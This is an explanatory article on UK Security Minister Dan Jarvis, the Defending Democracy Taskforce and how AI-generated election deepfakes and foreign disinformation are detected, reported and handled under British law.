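# Dan Jarvis, the Defending Democracy Taskforce and AI-enabled election interference

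## Who Dan Jarvis is and how the Taskforce works

Dan Jarvis is the United Kingdom's Security Minister, responsible for dealing with terrorism and hostile foreign states. As part of the job, he chairs the Defending Democracy Taskforce (the Taskforce), a group of ministers, officials, police and intelligence agencies that has coordinated the protection of British elections, political institutions and politicians since 2022. It covers threats to MPs' lives, foreign money, hacking and false content online, some of it made with artificial intelligence (AI). Jarvis talks often about hostile states and intimidation but says little about AI, and usually refers questions about it to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

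Jarvis was born in Nottingham in 1972 and served in the Parachute Regiment, with tours in Kosovo, Northern Ireland, Iraq and Afghanistan. He left the army as a major in 2011 to stand for Labour in a by-election in Barnsley, which he won. From 2018 to 2022 he was also mayor of what is now South Yorkshire. Keir Starmer made him Security Minister in July 2024, after Labour won the general election. The Prime Minister's Office announced his promotion to Defence Secretary on 11 June 2026 (*Ministerial appointment*, 2026) and named Dame Angela Eagle as the new Security Minister the next day (*Ministerial appointments*, 2026). Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July. Jarvis left the defence post on 20 July and was Security Minister again the next day.

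The Security Minister has chaired the Taskforce since Tom Tugendhat, a Conservative, founded it while in that post. On that basis, Eagle would have chaired it for a little over five weeks before Jarvis, the current chair, returned to the role.

Foreign interference is covert, deceptive or coercive activity for a foreign state that aims to affect another country's politics. The House of Lords Library (2026) distinguishes it from legitimate open influence, such as diplomacy. In a clear recent case, a court sentenced Nathan Gill, a former member of the European Parliament, for accepting bribes linked to the Russian state while he held elected office. Disinformation is false or manipulated content that someone spreads on purpose to deceive. When people share the same content in good faith, it is called misinformation. In October 2024, for example, the UK sanctioned three Russian disinformation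 agencies that were trying, among other things, to incite anti-Ukraine protests across Europe (Jarvis, 2025, *Response to the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy (JCNSS) letter*).

A deepfake is AI-generated or AI-altered video, audio or imagery that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. According to Hansard (2026), the record of parliamentary debates, Jarvis mentioned deepfakes in the Commons in March 2026, but he meant sexually explicit ones, which he listed among the illegal images that online services must deal with. An electoral example would be a fake recording of a candidate announcing her withdrawal. Deepfakes and foreign interference sometimes overlap, but a British prankster can make a deepfake of a British candidate without any foreign state being involved, and a foreign state can bribe a politician without using fake content. Different authorities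 handle these two cases, which is much of the reason for having a coordinating body.

### Origin and mandate

Tugendhat set up the Taskforce in 2022. In a written answer in July 2023, reprinted on the website Parallel Parliament as *Defending Democracy Taskforce* (2023), he called it an "enduring Government function" and said its purpose was to protect the UK's democratic integrity from foreign influence. The MP had asked whether the Taskforce would publish a plan of action and a report on its conclusions, and others have made similar requests ever since.

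In government, Labour kept the Taskforce, and Jarvis sought what he called a "refreshed mandate" for it from Starmer. As shadow minister before the 2024 election, he had received Home Office briefings on its preparations. He explained the mandate's terms in March 2025 to the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy (JCNSS), which draws its members from both Houses of Parliament and has done most of the public questioning of the Taskforce (*Oral evidence*, 2025). He said the basic pillars had not changed: the safety and security of elections, the protection of democratic institutions against cyberattack and other foreign interference, and a stronger democratic society, which includes making people harder to mislead online.

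The pillars may be the same, but the Taskforce's emphasis has moved since 2023, when Tugendhat described its work in terms of foreign influence. In September 2025 Jarvis told MPs that he chaired the Taskforce on the Prime Minister's behalf and that Starmer had recently renewed its mandate (Hansard, *Official Secrets Act Debate*, 2025). In March 2026 he described that mandate as tackling "the full spectrum of threats to our democracy" (Hansard), and then spent nearly all of his statement on harassment, policing and protests outside politicians' homes. He named no foreign state. Much of the abuse that MPs and councillors report comes from people in Britain, so the Taskforce now covers a large domestic problem as well as foreign influence.

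### Members, meetings and the line to the Prime Minister

The Taskforce's chair comes from the Home Office. Its core members include the Cabinet Office, DSIT and the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government, which is responsible for election law. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence with the Minister for Security, Home Office* (2026), which summarises a letter Jarvis sent to MPs in January 2026, also lists the Foreign Office, law enforcement, the intelligence agencies and the Electoral Commission, the independent regulator of elections and political finance. Parliament's authorities also work with the Taskforce, and ministers from the devolved nations joined a meeting on 11 March 2026, ahead of that May's elections.

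Jarvis set out the Taskforce's chain of authority in his 16 April 2025 letter to the JCNSS. Senior officials meet regularly, and small groups of ministers meet when a particular subject requires it. The full ministerial Taskforce is a "decision-making forum" and reports to the Prime Minister through the National Security Council, the Cabinet committee on security that the Prime Minister chairs. Decisions that need collective ministerial agreement go to the Council.

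In the same letter he disclosed that the Taskforce had met three times at ministerial level since the July 2024 general election, or roughly once a quarter. A senior committee can do useful work at that pace if officials keep things moving between meetings, and Jarvis said they do. But ministers who meet every three months can't run the response to a fake video that gets a million views within a day.

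That sort of work falls to the Joint Election Security and Preparedness Unit (JESP), a standing team of civil servants split between the Cabinet Office and the housing ministry. The government set it up in April 2023, according to Beyond the Vote's summary of a letter from the minister Samantha Dixon, *Correspondence with the Minister for Building Safety, Fire and Democracy, MHCLG* (2026). The Taskforce made the unit permanent, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Espionage*. Before every election, JESP writes and distributes security guidance for candidates, covering their physical safety, the role of the police, cyber security and how to report online abuse. It also works with local councils, the devolved administrations and the Electoral Commission, as the minister Abena Oppong-Asare said in Parallel Parliament's *Elections* (2025).

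As polling day approaches, JESP activates the Election Cell, a temporary group in which the Home Office, DSIT, the Cabinet Office, the Foreign Office, the police, the intelligence agencies and the Electoral Commission work together to manage security risks, including disinformation as it emerges. Parallel Parliament's *Defending Democracy Taskforce* (2026) records that Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, confirmed on 23 March 2026 that JESP was setting up a cell for the local elections in England and the devolved elections in Scotland and Wales. If a deepfake of a candidate surfaced in the last week of a campaign, officials in the cell would compare what they knew about it, and what happened next would depend on each body's powers.

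### What "fulcrum point" means

Jarvis likes to describe the Taskforce as a "fulcrum point". He used the phrase several times before the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy in March 2025, and it came up again in the Commons a year later. He told the committee that the Taskforce was the mechanism for getting government's resources to the right place at the right time. In Hansard he added that it provides "a single version of the truth" for departments, police and the Electoral Commission. The Taskforce is meant to give them all the same account of the threat and settle who does what about it.

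Its reach beyond that is less clear. At the 2025 hearing, Lord Sedwill, a former Cabinet Secretary, asked whether the Taskforce could respond to a cyberattack on an election by non-cyber means, such as sanctions. Jarvis said this was within its remit. But when the chair, Matt Western, asked how the Taskforce's work differed from the Cabinet Office's, Jarvis repeated that the Taskforce was the fulcrum point and described JESP, which is partly a Cabinet Office team. He was more exact in his April letter, writing that the National Security Secretariat, which is part of the Cabinet Office, leads on foreign interference and brings updates to the Taskforce.

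The main responsibilities divide as follows.

| Body | What it decides or leads on |
|---|---|
| National Security Council | Collective agreement among ministers, where a decision needs it |
| Cabinet Office | Foreign interference policy; national security checks on business takeovers |
| DSIT | The government's dealings with social media platforms; AI policy |
| Ofcom | Enforcement of the Online Safety Act, the 2023 law on illegal content |
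| Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government | Election policy, including the rules on donations |
| Electoral Commission | Independent regulation of elections and political finance |
| Police forces | Investigations and operational decisions |

During the 2024 campaign, DSIT officials referred posts to the platforms when they thought the posts broke the platforms' own rules, but Jarvis acknowledged that DSIT "could not require platforms to remove content". The Taskforce has no power to require this either. Jarvis relies on persuasion with the police. After MPs complained that support from their local forces varied, he wrote to every Chief Constable in April 2025 asking for consistency. When the shadow minister Katie Lam raised policing priorities in March 2026, he reminded her that the police are operationally independent.

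AI follows the same pattern. In the March 2026 debate, the Labour MP Dawn Butler told Jarvis that the industry was moving too fast for guardrails and that the law should protect people's voices and images instead. According to Hansard, Jarvis replied that DSIT had a very important role in these matters and that the Taskforce discussed them "on a very regular basis". He offered no view on her proposal.

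### Does it have enough weight?

The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy (2025) made the most serious challenge to the Taskforce's standing in a letter to Jarvis on 16 July 2025, which said the Taskforce's ability to influence the top levels of government was "in question". The committee noted that the official list of National Security Council members did not include the Taskforce's chair as a permanent member, although the chair had been one under some earlier arrangements. Ministers from the Treasury and the Department for Business and Trade did not regularly attend the Taskforce either. Jarvis had confirmed in April that the Treasury was not a standing member, adding that departments on the Taskforce engaged with it "as required".

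The committee used China as its test case. A new register for people working on behalf of foreign governments had come into force on 1 July 2025, with an enhanced tier for states that pose a greater risk. Ministers had put Russia and Iran there but not China, although Tugendhat had told the Commons that MI5 thought the scheme was not worth having without China in the enhanced tier. The committee also pointed to uncertainty over China's plans for a large new embassy in London. It argued that economic dependence gives a foreign state long-term leverage over British politics, so the Taskforce should be present when ministers weigh trade against security. It asked Jarvis to start by getting Treasury and trade ministers and officials to attend the Taskforce routinely. In the same letter, it also wanted the Taskforce to monitor how interference affects public trust as well as election results.

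The Taskforce can reasonably leave China policy to others, because it exists to protect elections and the people who take part in them, and a group that tried to do both might do neither properly. The government also has other ways to protect economic security, such as the Cabinet Office's power to intervene in takeovers. But Jarvis had told the committee in March that ministers discuss the "dynamic tension" between trade and security "not least at the National Security Council". If the arguments happen there, it matters a good deal whether the Taskforce's chair has a permanent seat. The committee had the stronger case on this point.

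The committee asked for a response by 8 October. The official listing dates Jarvis's reply, *Correspondence from Dan Jarvis MBE MP, Security Minister* (Jarvis, 2025), to 15 October, and the committee published it six days later. Jarvis had also become a minister in the Cabinet Office in September, which at least gave the Taskforce's chair a role in the department that leads on foreign interference.

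Another group of MPs doubted that a central coordinating body could make up for dividing the work among so many departments. Emily Thornberry, who chairs the Commons Foreign Affairs Committee, complained to ministers in January 2026 that no single department was responsible for monitoring and countering hostile disinformation. Beyond the Vote also quotes the Foreign Office's admission that there was "more work to be done" to align departments. An MPs' report later called the official response "unnecessarily fragmented", according to *foreign disinformation warfare*, an article in the trade publication Professional Security.

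### What Parliament gets to see

Outsiders have little to judge the Taskforce by, because the Home Office has refused to release the group's agendas and minutes, citing national security. When an MP asked for more transparency in March 2025, Jarvis promised to update Parliament in due course and said he was due to give evidence to the JCNSS later that month, according to Parallel Parliament's *Defending Democracy Taskforce* (2025). His answer is dated 18 March, but he had already given that evidence on 17 March.

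The government also resisted publishing the Taskforce's review of transnational repression, meaning foreign states' harassment of people living in Britain. In June 2025 Jarvis ruled out publication because the findings were classified (Parallel Parliament, *Defending Democracy Taskforce*, 2025). When asked for a redacted version, he replied in July that his written statement of 14 May had already given a "transparent and comprehensive overview" (Parallel Parliament, *Defending Democracy Taskforce*, 2025). He had told the JCNSS that spring that the government had "pretty much got that balance right" between openness and secrecy.

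Some of this secrecy is unavoidable, since the intelligence agencies take part in the Taskforce and hostile states would read anything it published. But without even a list of decisions, nobody outside can tell which actions the Taskforce caused and which the police, DSIT or the Electoral Commission would have taken anyway.

Westminster Brief's *Defending Democracy Taskforce* records a January 2026 exchange in which a Labour peer asked the government to raise the Taskforce's status with an annual statement to Parliament on its work and key findings. She also asked it to consider publishing an overview of the known threats before each election. The minister called these valuable points and undertook to report back. Two months later, Jarvis described the Taskforce's work in a Commons statement, including new arrangements made in response to a Speaker's Conference on the security of MPs and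 candidates. He did not give an overview of the known threats or promise to make a statement every year.

The Taskforce's authority comes from the Prime Minister personally. Jarvis thought it "very important" to get a refreshed mandate when Starmer took office, and the question of renewing it arose again when Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026. A new mandate would be the obvious way to give the Taskforce a stronger position in government, or a duty to report on its work.

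## What Jarvis says about the threat, and the evidence for it

On 17 March 2025, eight months after the July 2024 general election, Jarvis gave the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy his fullest account of foreign interference in a British election. He said there had been no major information operations or cyber incidents during the campaign. In the transcript, *Defending democracy* (2025), he spoke of "relatively low levels of attempted interference activity". The government had judged that this activity did not reach "the relevant thresholds" for influencing the outcome. He didn't explain what the thresholds were or who had set them.

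He named only one operation, Doppelganger, a network that the government attributes to Russia. He said it had promoted pro-Russian messages to disrupt the election, while the Foreign Office monitored it and other known Russian networks. Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, a DSIT minister who gave evidence alongside him, said the Foreign Office had exposed the Social Design Agency, a Russian-sponsored organisation, over Doppelganger, and that the G7 countries had then responded together.

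In the same answer, Jarvis said that the 2024 election had come earlier than most people expected and that few had thought it would be close. Had it been closer and later, he said, "it might have been a different story". If Russia made little effort because the result looked settled, the 2024 campaign is poor evidence of how British defences would cope with a determined attempt. The committee reached much the same conclusion that July, when it welcomed the assessment but warned that the next election might not be so secure.

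The committee also asked for an assessment of how well Britain's responses worked as a deterrent. Jarvis's letter of April 2025 listed the measures without assessing their effect. It described the exposure of Star Blizzard, a hacking group that British officials consider almost certainly subordinate to a unit of Russia's security service, the FSB. The group had targeted prominent people, and the government judged that Russia meant to use what the group stole to interfere in British politics. The UK sanctioned two of its members.

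### Russia and the algorithms

Jarvis's language was stronger by 5 March 2026, when the Labour MP Peter Swallow asked for his assessment of trends in disinformation by foreign states. According to Hansard's *Foreign State Actors* (2026), Jarvis called it "an immediate and evolving threat", particularly from Russia, and described divisive operations that manipulate public discourse. He said the government had sanctioned 38 organisations for information warfare since 2024.

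That figure measures the government's response. Swallow had asked about levels of disinformation, but Jarvis gave no figure for them, so his answer doesn't show whether the problem had grown since he called it relatively low. The two descriptions could both be true, because in 2025 he was talking about attempts to interfere in one six-week campaign, and in 2026 about Russian activity all year round.

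A week later, on 12 March, a Labour MP asked whether the Taskforce had looked at the algorithms that reward "rage-baiting and extremist opinions". In his reply, reproduced by Westminster Brief, Jarvis said the Taskforce had discussed algorithms on a number of occasions and that DSIT led on them. He repeated a comparison he had heard, that people used to go into a library and choose a book, whereas forces well beyond their control now often direct what they see online. He said that everyone should be very concerned about this, and that he certainly was.

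He rarely comes this close to giving a personal view of how technology affects politics. The algorithms are the recommendation systems that choose which posts each user sees. Jarvis did not call them AI, accuse a foreign state of manipulating them or propose a remedy. In the same debate, Tugendhat raised TikTok and China's promotion of divisive stories. Jarvis replied that a huge amount of work was under way and that ministers did not often go into the detail.

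In October 2026, Vijay Rangarajan, the chief executive of the Electoral Commission, lent some support to Jarvis's concern when he told a Conservative conference event that the Commission had detected signs of "algorithmic bias" in at least one UK election. Ball (2026) notes in *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours* that interference of this kind would probably require the involvement of a social media company itself. Such interference would be more serious than a recommendation system that favours angry posts because people click on them, though the Commission has reported only signs of it.

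### The argument over 2016

The most recent view attributed to Jarvis comes second-hand, from the Foreign Office minister Stephen Doughty, and lacks any detail or qualification Jarvis may have attached. In October 2026 Burnham told the podcast *The Rest Is Politics* that, on arriving in Downing Street, he had asked whether Russia interfered in the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, and had received a clear yes. Doughty then had to explain the remark on Sky News. *Russian attempts to interfere in Brexit vote failed, Foreign Office minister says* (Self, 2026) quotes him as saying that Jarvis had been "very clear that they've attempted to, [but] they haven't succeeded".

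Other parts of the government took the same line. Downing Street said that Burnham did not think the interference had affected the result, according to PoliticsHome's *Andy Burnham Says Brexit Result Was Legitimate Despite Russian Interference* (2026). Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, confirmed the attempt but spoke of its "comparative unimpressiveness". His central point was that there is "a really important difference between interference attempted and outcome swayed", according to *MI5 chief confirms Russian interference in Brexit referendum* (Black, 2026), which reproduces a report from The Independent. That week he also described Russia as "aggressor number one", according to Euronews' *Russia remains 'aggressor number one,' UK's MI5 spy agency chief warns* (2026).

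McCallum's distinction is right, but there is little evidence on its second half, whether interference has succeeded. Self recalls a 2020 finding by Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee that ministers had never fully assessed how Russian state media and "troll" accounts affected the referendum. Without such an assessment, ministers can say that they know of no evidence that Russia changed the result, but that is a weaker claim than "They haven't succeeded".

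It also depends on what Russia wanted. If the aim was to make British people doubt their own votes, it is a modest success that the Prime Minister and his opponents are arguing about 2016 ten years later. McCallum made a similar point when he warned that Putin's trolls would be "delighted" if the controversy went on. Burnham argued that raising it would help voters in France and Germany, who face their own elections, to know where some of the politics they see comes from. Both arguments have some merit, and the government has not chosen between them.

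### What he has said about AI

At the March 2025 hearing, Lord Sarfraz asked Jarvis how worried he was about what models like DeepSeek's would mean for the information that citizens consume. DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company whose models other people can download and adapt. Jarvis replied, "I worry about a lot of things. That is one." He then passed the question to Baroness Jones because it related more directly to her area. She talked about a code of practice on AI and cyber security, and said the technology people use is a personal choice.

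Baroness Jones had also taken the hearing's question on deepfakes, which came from the Labour MP Tanmanjeet Singh Dhesi. He said that deepfakes had not caused major issues in 2024 and asked whether the danger of AI-powered disinformation was overhyped. She said that the Online Safety Act covered deepfakes and that the government was working on ways to detect them. She didn't say whether the danger was overhyped, and Jarvis added nothing.

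He did mention AI-generated deepfakes in his letter the following month, calling media literacy "a key tool" for building people's resilience to them and to misinformation and disinformation. Media literacy here means teaching people to question what they see online. DSIT had given almost £3 million in grants for such projects since 2022, including £500,000 in 2024 to expand two programmes for teachers, parents and children aged 11 to 16. The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy replied that it had not seen enough evidence of a commitment to media literacy, and that an earlier three-year programme had expired.

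The committee had a point, because lessons for schoolchildren do little to help a 60-year-old who sees a convincing fake of a candidate two days before polling. The lessons may well be useful over a decade, and many of those children will vote sooner now that the government is lowering the voting age to 16.

Jarvis's other notable answer on AI was to an MP who asked in February 2026 whether the next National Risk Register, the government's public list of the most serious risks facing the country, would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied for the Cabinet Office that the 2025 register already listed AI as a chronic risk and that DSIT kept a separate AI risk register, which included loss of control. He did not say whether the next national register would include it too. Written answers set out a department's position,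 so this one is not good evidence of Jarvis's personal convictions.

Tugendhat also referred such questions to DSIT before Jarvis took the job, naming it as the lead department in an answer in January 2024. The arrangement may now be changing. In October 2026 the AI Minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced new defences against AI risks, including preparations for serious incidents involving autonomous AI agents. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) lists the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport among the bodies issuing the announcement, but not DSIT.

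Burnham has been blunter than his Security Minister. In his speech to the United Nations in September 2026, he described a Russian campaign that used bots, fake websites and the forged branding of 28 British organisations, and said "we know that AI will multiply the threat". He also announced a National Centre for Information Defence. *Burnham announces plan for new UK center to fight disinformation* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Cabinet Office is understood to be leading the early work and that Burnham gave few details. Nigel Farage, the leader of Reform UK, accused the government of using foreign bots as an "excuse" to clamp down on free speech.

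### Did interference have "no notable impact"?

The official judgement on 2024 is probably right about the result. The government was watching known Russian networks during the campaign, and the winner was never much in doubt. But the result of a lopsided election is poor evidence about smaller effects, because an operation could shift some votes, or persuade some people to stay at home, without coming close to changing who governs. Since the thresholds are secret, nobody outside government can tell how large an effect would have counted as notable.

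Romania cancelled an election over its concerns about interference, and the US Vice-President, JD Vance, criticised it for doing so. Baroness Fall asked Jarvis at the 2025 hearing whether Vance had a point. He declined to answer, citing the delicate state of diplomacy over Ukraine. That was understandable for a minister, but it left open what the British government would do if interference crossed its own thresholds.

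The JCNSS thought the official test measured the wrong thing. It cited Professor Rory Cormac, who had told its predecessor committee that the bigger threat was to the "perceived legitimacy" of elections and people's trust in the outcome. Jarvis had agreed at the hearing that damage to trust was "certainly" an ongoing risk. When Bill Esterson asked how the government monitored it over the long term, Jarvis talked about working closely with allies. The committee therefore asked that the Taskforce track trust and participation as well as results.

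After the May 2026 elections in England, the Electoral Commission reported that public confidence in the electoral process remained strong. *Learning from the 2026 elections* (Lowther, 2026) summarises the Commission's report and notes that turnout reached 41.2% across several types of council, the highest at comparable local elections for a decade. Any false content in circulation did not cause a visible collapse in trust or participation. However, turnout depends on many things, and a national average could hide a loss of confidence among the people who saw the most false content.

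### Seeing a fake, believing it and voting differently

Claims about deepfakes tend not to distinguish between three things that need separate evidence: how many people see one, how many of those people believe it, and how many then change their vote or decide not to vote. Nearly all of the British polling is about how many people see deepfakes.

The best-known recent figure comes from the think tank Demos and the polling company Opinium. Lepper (2026) reports in *Almost one in three voters saw 'deepfake' AI content of candidates* that 30% of respondents said they had seen a deepfake or an AI-generated video, image or audio clip about a candidate or politician. Demos concluded that deepfakes were "already flooding people's social media feeds". Opinium (2026) surveyed 2,005 UK adults online between 30 April and 6 May 2026, just before the local and devolved elections, and weighted the results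 to represent the population. It also enlarged its samples in Scotland and Wales to 1,000 each.

The survey can't support that conclusion. Its category is wider than deepfakes, since it would also include a cartoonish AI image that nobody could mistake for a photograph. It also relies on people recognising what they saw. Cooke (2026) reports that 39% of respondents were unsure whether they had seen a deepfake, and that 43% were not confident they could identify one, against 38% who were. Some of the 30% must have mistaken real footage for fake, and some of those who said no must have been fooled, but nobody knows which error was more common.

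The Electoral Commission's research after the May elections reportedly found that only about one in ten people had encountered a deepfake, although over half had encountered misinformation. Differences in question wording could account for much of the gap between one in ten and three in ten, so anyone quoting either figure should include the question asked.

There is no clear trend from 2024 either. That year Ofcom found that 60% of people had seen false or misleading material about the general election in the previous week, according to the fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026). Ofcom also found that 56% were concerned about the effect of deepfakes on the election, and 46% were not sure whether they had seen one. The share who were unsure was 39% in the 2026 survey, but a different organisation ran that survey and asked the question differently, so the fall may not reflect a real change.

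The 2024 and 2026 surveys do show that a great many people don't trust their own ability to tell real recordings from fakes. That matters even if few fakes are in circulation, because a politician caught on a genuine recording can then dismiss it as AI. This can happen without any action by a foreign state, and it bears directly on Cormac's point about trust.

The evidence that fakes change votes is weaker still. Rangarajan said that a fake like the one showing the Irish presidential candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race would "move a significant amount of votes" in Britain. He may well be right, because a false withdrawal gives supporters a reason to stay at home and leaves little time for a correction. But this is an experienced official's prediction, and Connolly won her election. To test it, researchers would have to compare voters who saw such a fake with similar voters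 who did not, which the Opinium and Ofcom surveys were not designed to do.

### Foreign or home-grown

Readers cannot tell from these exposure figures who made the content, so the 30% figure is not evidence of Russian activity. In October 2025 a fake video showed the Conservative MP George Freeman announcing that he had joined Reform UK. A constituent could not tell from the clip whether a local prankster, a political opponent or a foreign agency had made it. Jarvis's assessment of 2024 covered foreign interference, so it is not evidence that domestic fakes did no harm.

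The two also mix once content starts to spread. The Online Information Advisory Committee (2026), which advises Ofcom, writes that "if you deceive me and I repeat your lies, your disinformation becomes my misinformation". A Russian account can start a rumour that thousands of British users then pass on in good faith. Jarvis faced the domestic side of this problem after the 2024 Southport murders, when false claims spread online while ministers held back for fear of prejudicing a trial. He told the JCNSS that social media was putting the established principles for how government communicates in a crisis "under very significant strain".

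The government's newest official statement of the risk doesn't separate the two either. On 14 July 2026, while Jarvis was Defence Secretary, the government added interference in the democratic process to the National Risk Register as one of seven new risks. The definition, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, covers attacks on election infrastructure, "deterioration of the online information space", intimidation of candidates or voters, and the hacking and leaking of sensitive information, along with any foreign involvement in these. The article gives likelihood and impact scores for the new cyber risks, such as a 5–25% chance of a major attack on data centres, but none for democratic interference.

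The entry shows that the government now thinks emergency planners should prepare for the problem. It is not evidence that interference has increased, since the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) describes the register as a planning tool, not a prediction. The announcement mentions the rapid spread of AI, but in connection with cyberattacks on data centres, water supplies and police systems. The entry puts deepfakes, hacking and threats to candidates under one heading, so the police, the platforms and the Electoral Commission would each need to prepare for a different part of the risk.

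## How fake content about elections is detected, reported and removed

In October 2025 a deepfake video appeared to show Catherine Connolly, a candidate for the Irish presidency, announcing that the election was cancelled and that she was withdrawing. As Ball describes, it also urged her supporters not to vote. None of it was true, and Connolly won. Suppose a similar video of a British candidate went online at nine o'clock on a Monday morning, three days before a general election. Somebody would have to find it, warn the candidate, get the platforms to remove it and tell people who had already watched it that it was fake. Several bodies share this work, but most of them can only ask others to act.

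Burnham abolished DSIT, the department that did much of this work, in his first week as Prime Minister, according to *Burnham’s Opportunity to Rethink Information Resilience*, a commentary from the defence think tank RUSI. He divided its work between the Cabinet Office, the business department and the Department for Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), which took over the Online Safety Act. Statements about DSIT by Jarvis and other ministers in 2025 and early 2026 therefore describe arrangements that have since changed.

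### Finding the video

The government's main team for monitoring online content was DSIT's National Security Online Information Team. Baroness Jones told the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy in March 2025 that it "monitors everything that is happening online", which can't be literally true. In January 2026 Kanishka Narayan, then DSIT's minister for AI and online safety, described a narrower activity, open-source monitoring for threats to democratic processes, according to the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Correspondence with the Minister for AI and Online Safety, DSIT* (2026). Open-source monitoring covers only material that anyone can see, so if the video were shared in private WhatsApp groups, officials would probably miss it until someone posted it publicly or complained.

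The Electoral Commission is developing a system that would use AI software to analyse posts in real time and flag suspicious ones to its staff. They would review each one and warn the candidate or party about any that met the Commission's thresholds, ideally within three hours of the post's first appearance. Vijay Rangarajan, the Commission's chief executive, chose three hours because "that's the sort of time for it to go viral", Ball reports.

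The Commission tried this out during the May 2026 local elections. The software checked about three million posts and flagged 147, or roughly one in 20,000. Staff judged ten of those "really quite misleading", and the Commission referred them to social media companies or the police. The other 137, or 93%, were not necessarily detection errors, because some may have been real deepfakes that were harmless or obvious jokes. The Commission would have to check a sample of the unflagged posts by hand to estimate how many fakes the software missed.

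Rangarajan said the posts "didn't really have a giant effect", so the pilot was not much of a test under pressure. A general election would produce far more posts, and a determined attacker could release hundreds of versions of the same video. Martin cites a New York Times report that state-linked actors in Iran and China have begun running influence campaigns with largely autonomous AI systems.

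The Commission calls its approach "perpetrator neutral", meaning it would send the same warning whether the video came from abroad or from within the UK. This is sensible with three days to go, since tracing the maker usually takes weeks or months. But the Commission would only warn the candidate, who would then have to respond with whatever help other authorities could give. Rangarajan also doubted that the Commission was the right body to monitor social media on a large scale and thought others could do it better.

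The government has paid for work on tools that tell real recordings from fake ones. DSIT and the Home Office ran a "deepfake detection challenge" for researchers and companies. By March 2025 it had reached a second phase with the most promising prototypes. Jarvis described later work in his January 2026 letter to the Foreign Affairs Committee. Beyond the Vote's summary of the letter mentions a partnership with the private sector to assess detection technologies and create a framework for industry to adopt them. Jarvis declined to give operational details, citing national security. The partnership was still assessing tools at that point, so a candidate could not have relied on it in an emergency.

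A detection tool would hardly matter if a fake clip showed a candidate withdrawing, because she knows she is still standing and British rules don't let candidates withdraw after the deadline. Detection tools matter much more when a clip is presented as a private conversation and the candidate has only her own denial to rebut it.

### Asking the platforms

Once officials had found the video, they could refer it to the platforms. Jarvis wrote in his April 2025 letter that, before and during the 2024 election, DSIT met X, Google, Meta and TikTok to share information about trends, and referred individual posts that seemed likely to break a platform's terms of service. The online information team was a "trusted flagger", a status meant to make platforms take its reports seriously.

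Ministers have described the strength of this arrangement differently. Baroness Jones told the committee that through it "we can get social media companies to take that down". Jarvis wrote a month later that the next steps "lay solely with the platform". His version is more accurate, because DSIT had no power to make platforms remove posts. He added that the platforms had "largely engaged constructively and quickly", but did not say how many posts officials referred, how many the platforms removed or how long they took. The committee had asked whether he was satisfied with all of the companies. "Largely" suggests there were exceptions, but he did not identify them.

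RUSI's researchers argue that DSIT was badly placed to press these companies because it was also trying to attract their investment. Confronting them over weak enforcement "often lost out" to that aim. DCMS does not have this conflict, although the researchers acknowledge doubts about its influence in Whitehall.

Whether a referral of this kind leads to removal depends on how the platform interprets its own rules. Monaghan (2026), in *Big Tech is failing our democracy*, describes an AI-generated video that falsely showed a Scottish Labour councillor making inflammatory comments about refugees. Meta left it online. When the case went to the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, the company still maintained that the video broke no rules and did not need an AI label. The Board ordered Meta to remove it and called the company's protections against deepfakes "consistently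 and fundamentally inadequate".

Monaghan attacks the platforms fiercely, but the harshest criticism in her account comes from the Board. If DSIT had referred the councillor's video under the 2024 arrangements, Meta could have replied that it broke no rules. The false withdrawal should be easier to get removed, because it misleads people about the election itself and Meta would find it harder to defend. If Meta still refused, an appeal to the Board would be little use to a candidate with three days left before the vote.

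### What the law requires

Platforms have had a legal duty to deal with illegal content under the Online Safety Act since 17 March 2025, the day of the committee's hearing. Baroness Jones gave an assurance that afternoon that the Act covers deepfakes, but this was much too broad for political deepfakes, because a fake video of a politician is not illegal merely because it is fake. Mortimer (2026), in *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians*, reports that only sexualised deepfakes of politicians would be likely to breach the Act.

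A false withdrawal would have to fit some other offence, and there are four main possibilities. A "priority" offence is one that platforms must guard against before anybody complains.

| Offence | What it covers | Could it reach a fake made in Britain? | Priority offence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign interference, National Security Act 2023 | Interference, including by deception, with a link to a foreign power | Only if the maker had that link | Yes |
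| False communications, Online Safety Act 2023 | Sending a message known to be false, intending more than trivial psychological or physical harm to its audience | Yes, if the sender intended that kind of harm | No |
| False statements about candidates, section 106 of the Representation of the People Act 1983 | False claims about a candidate's character or conduct, made to affect the result; false claims of withdrawal, made to help a rival | Yes | No |
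| Undue influence, section 114A of the same Act | Pressing people to vote a certain way or not at all, including by deceiving them about how the election is run | Yes | No |

The two electoral offences fit the video best. Someone who knowingly published a false claim that a candidate had withdrawn, in order to help a rival, would already be breaking the 1983 Act. A prankster, or a foreign agency that wanted confusion and did not care who won, might not be. Neither offence obliges platforms to look for such videos in advance. Full Fact asked the government to make both priority offences. In 2021 a parliamentary committee made a similar request about disinformation on the running of elections, which the government of the day refused.

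Platforms must guard against the foreign interference offence, which Narayan told the Foreign Affairs Committee required "systemic action against state-sponsored disinformation". However, a platform's staff would have no quick way of knowing whether a foreign state was behind a fake video. RUSI's researchers call the offence "impracticable" for this reason and cite the Committee's view that the high standard of proof leaves a "loophole" for hostile states. The offence would not apply to a British prankster with no foreign link.

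George Freeman complained to the Metropolitan Police about a fake video of him defecting to Reform UK, which may well have been made in the UK. The force told him that the video did not meet the legal test for a crime, according to Mortimer. The electoral offences were little help because no general election was under way. He could have sued for defamation, but that is expensive and the accounts responsible are often anonymous. No one appears to have been prosecuted for malicious communications over a political deepfake either.

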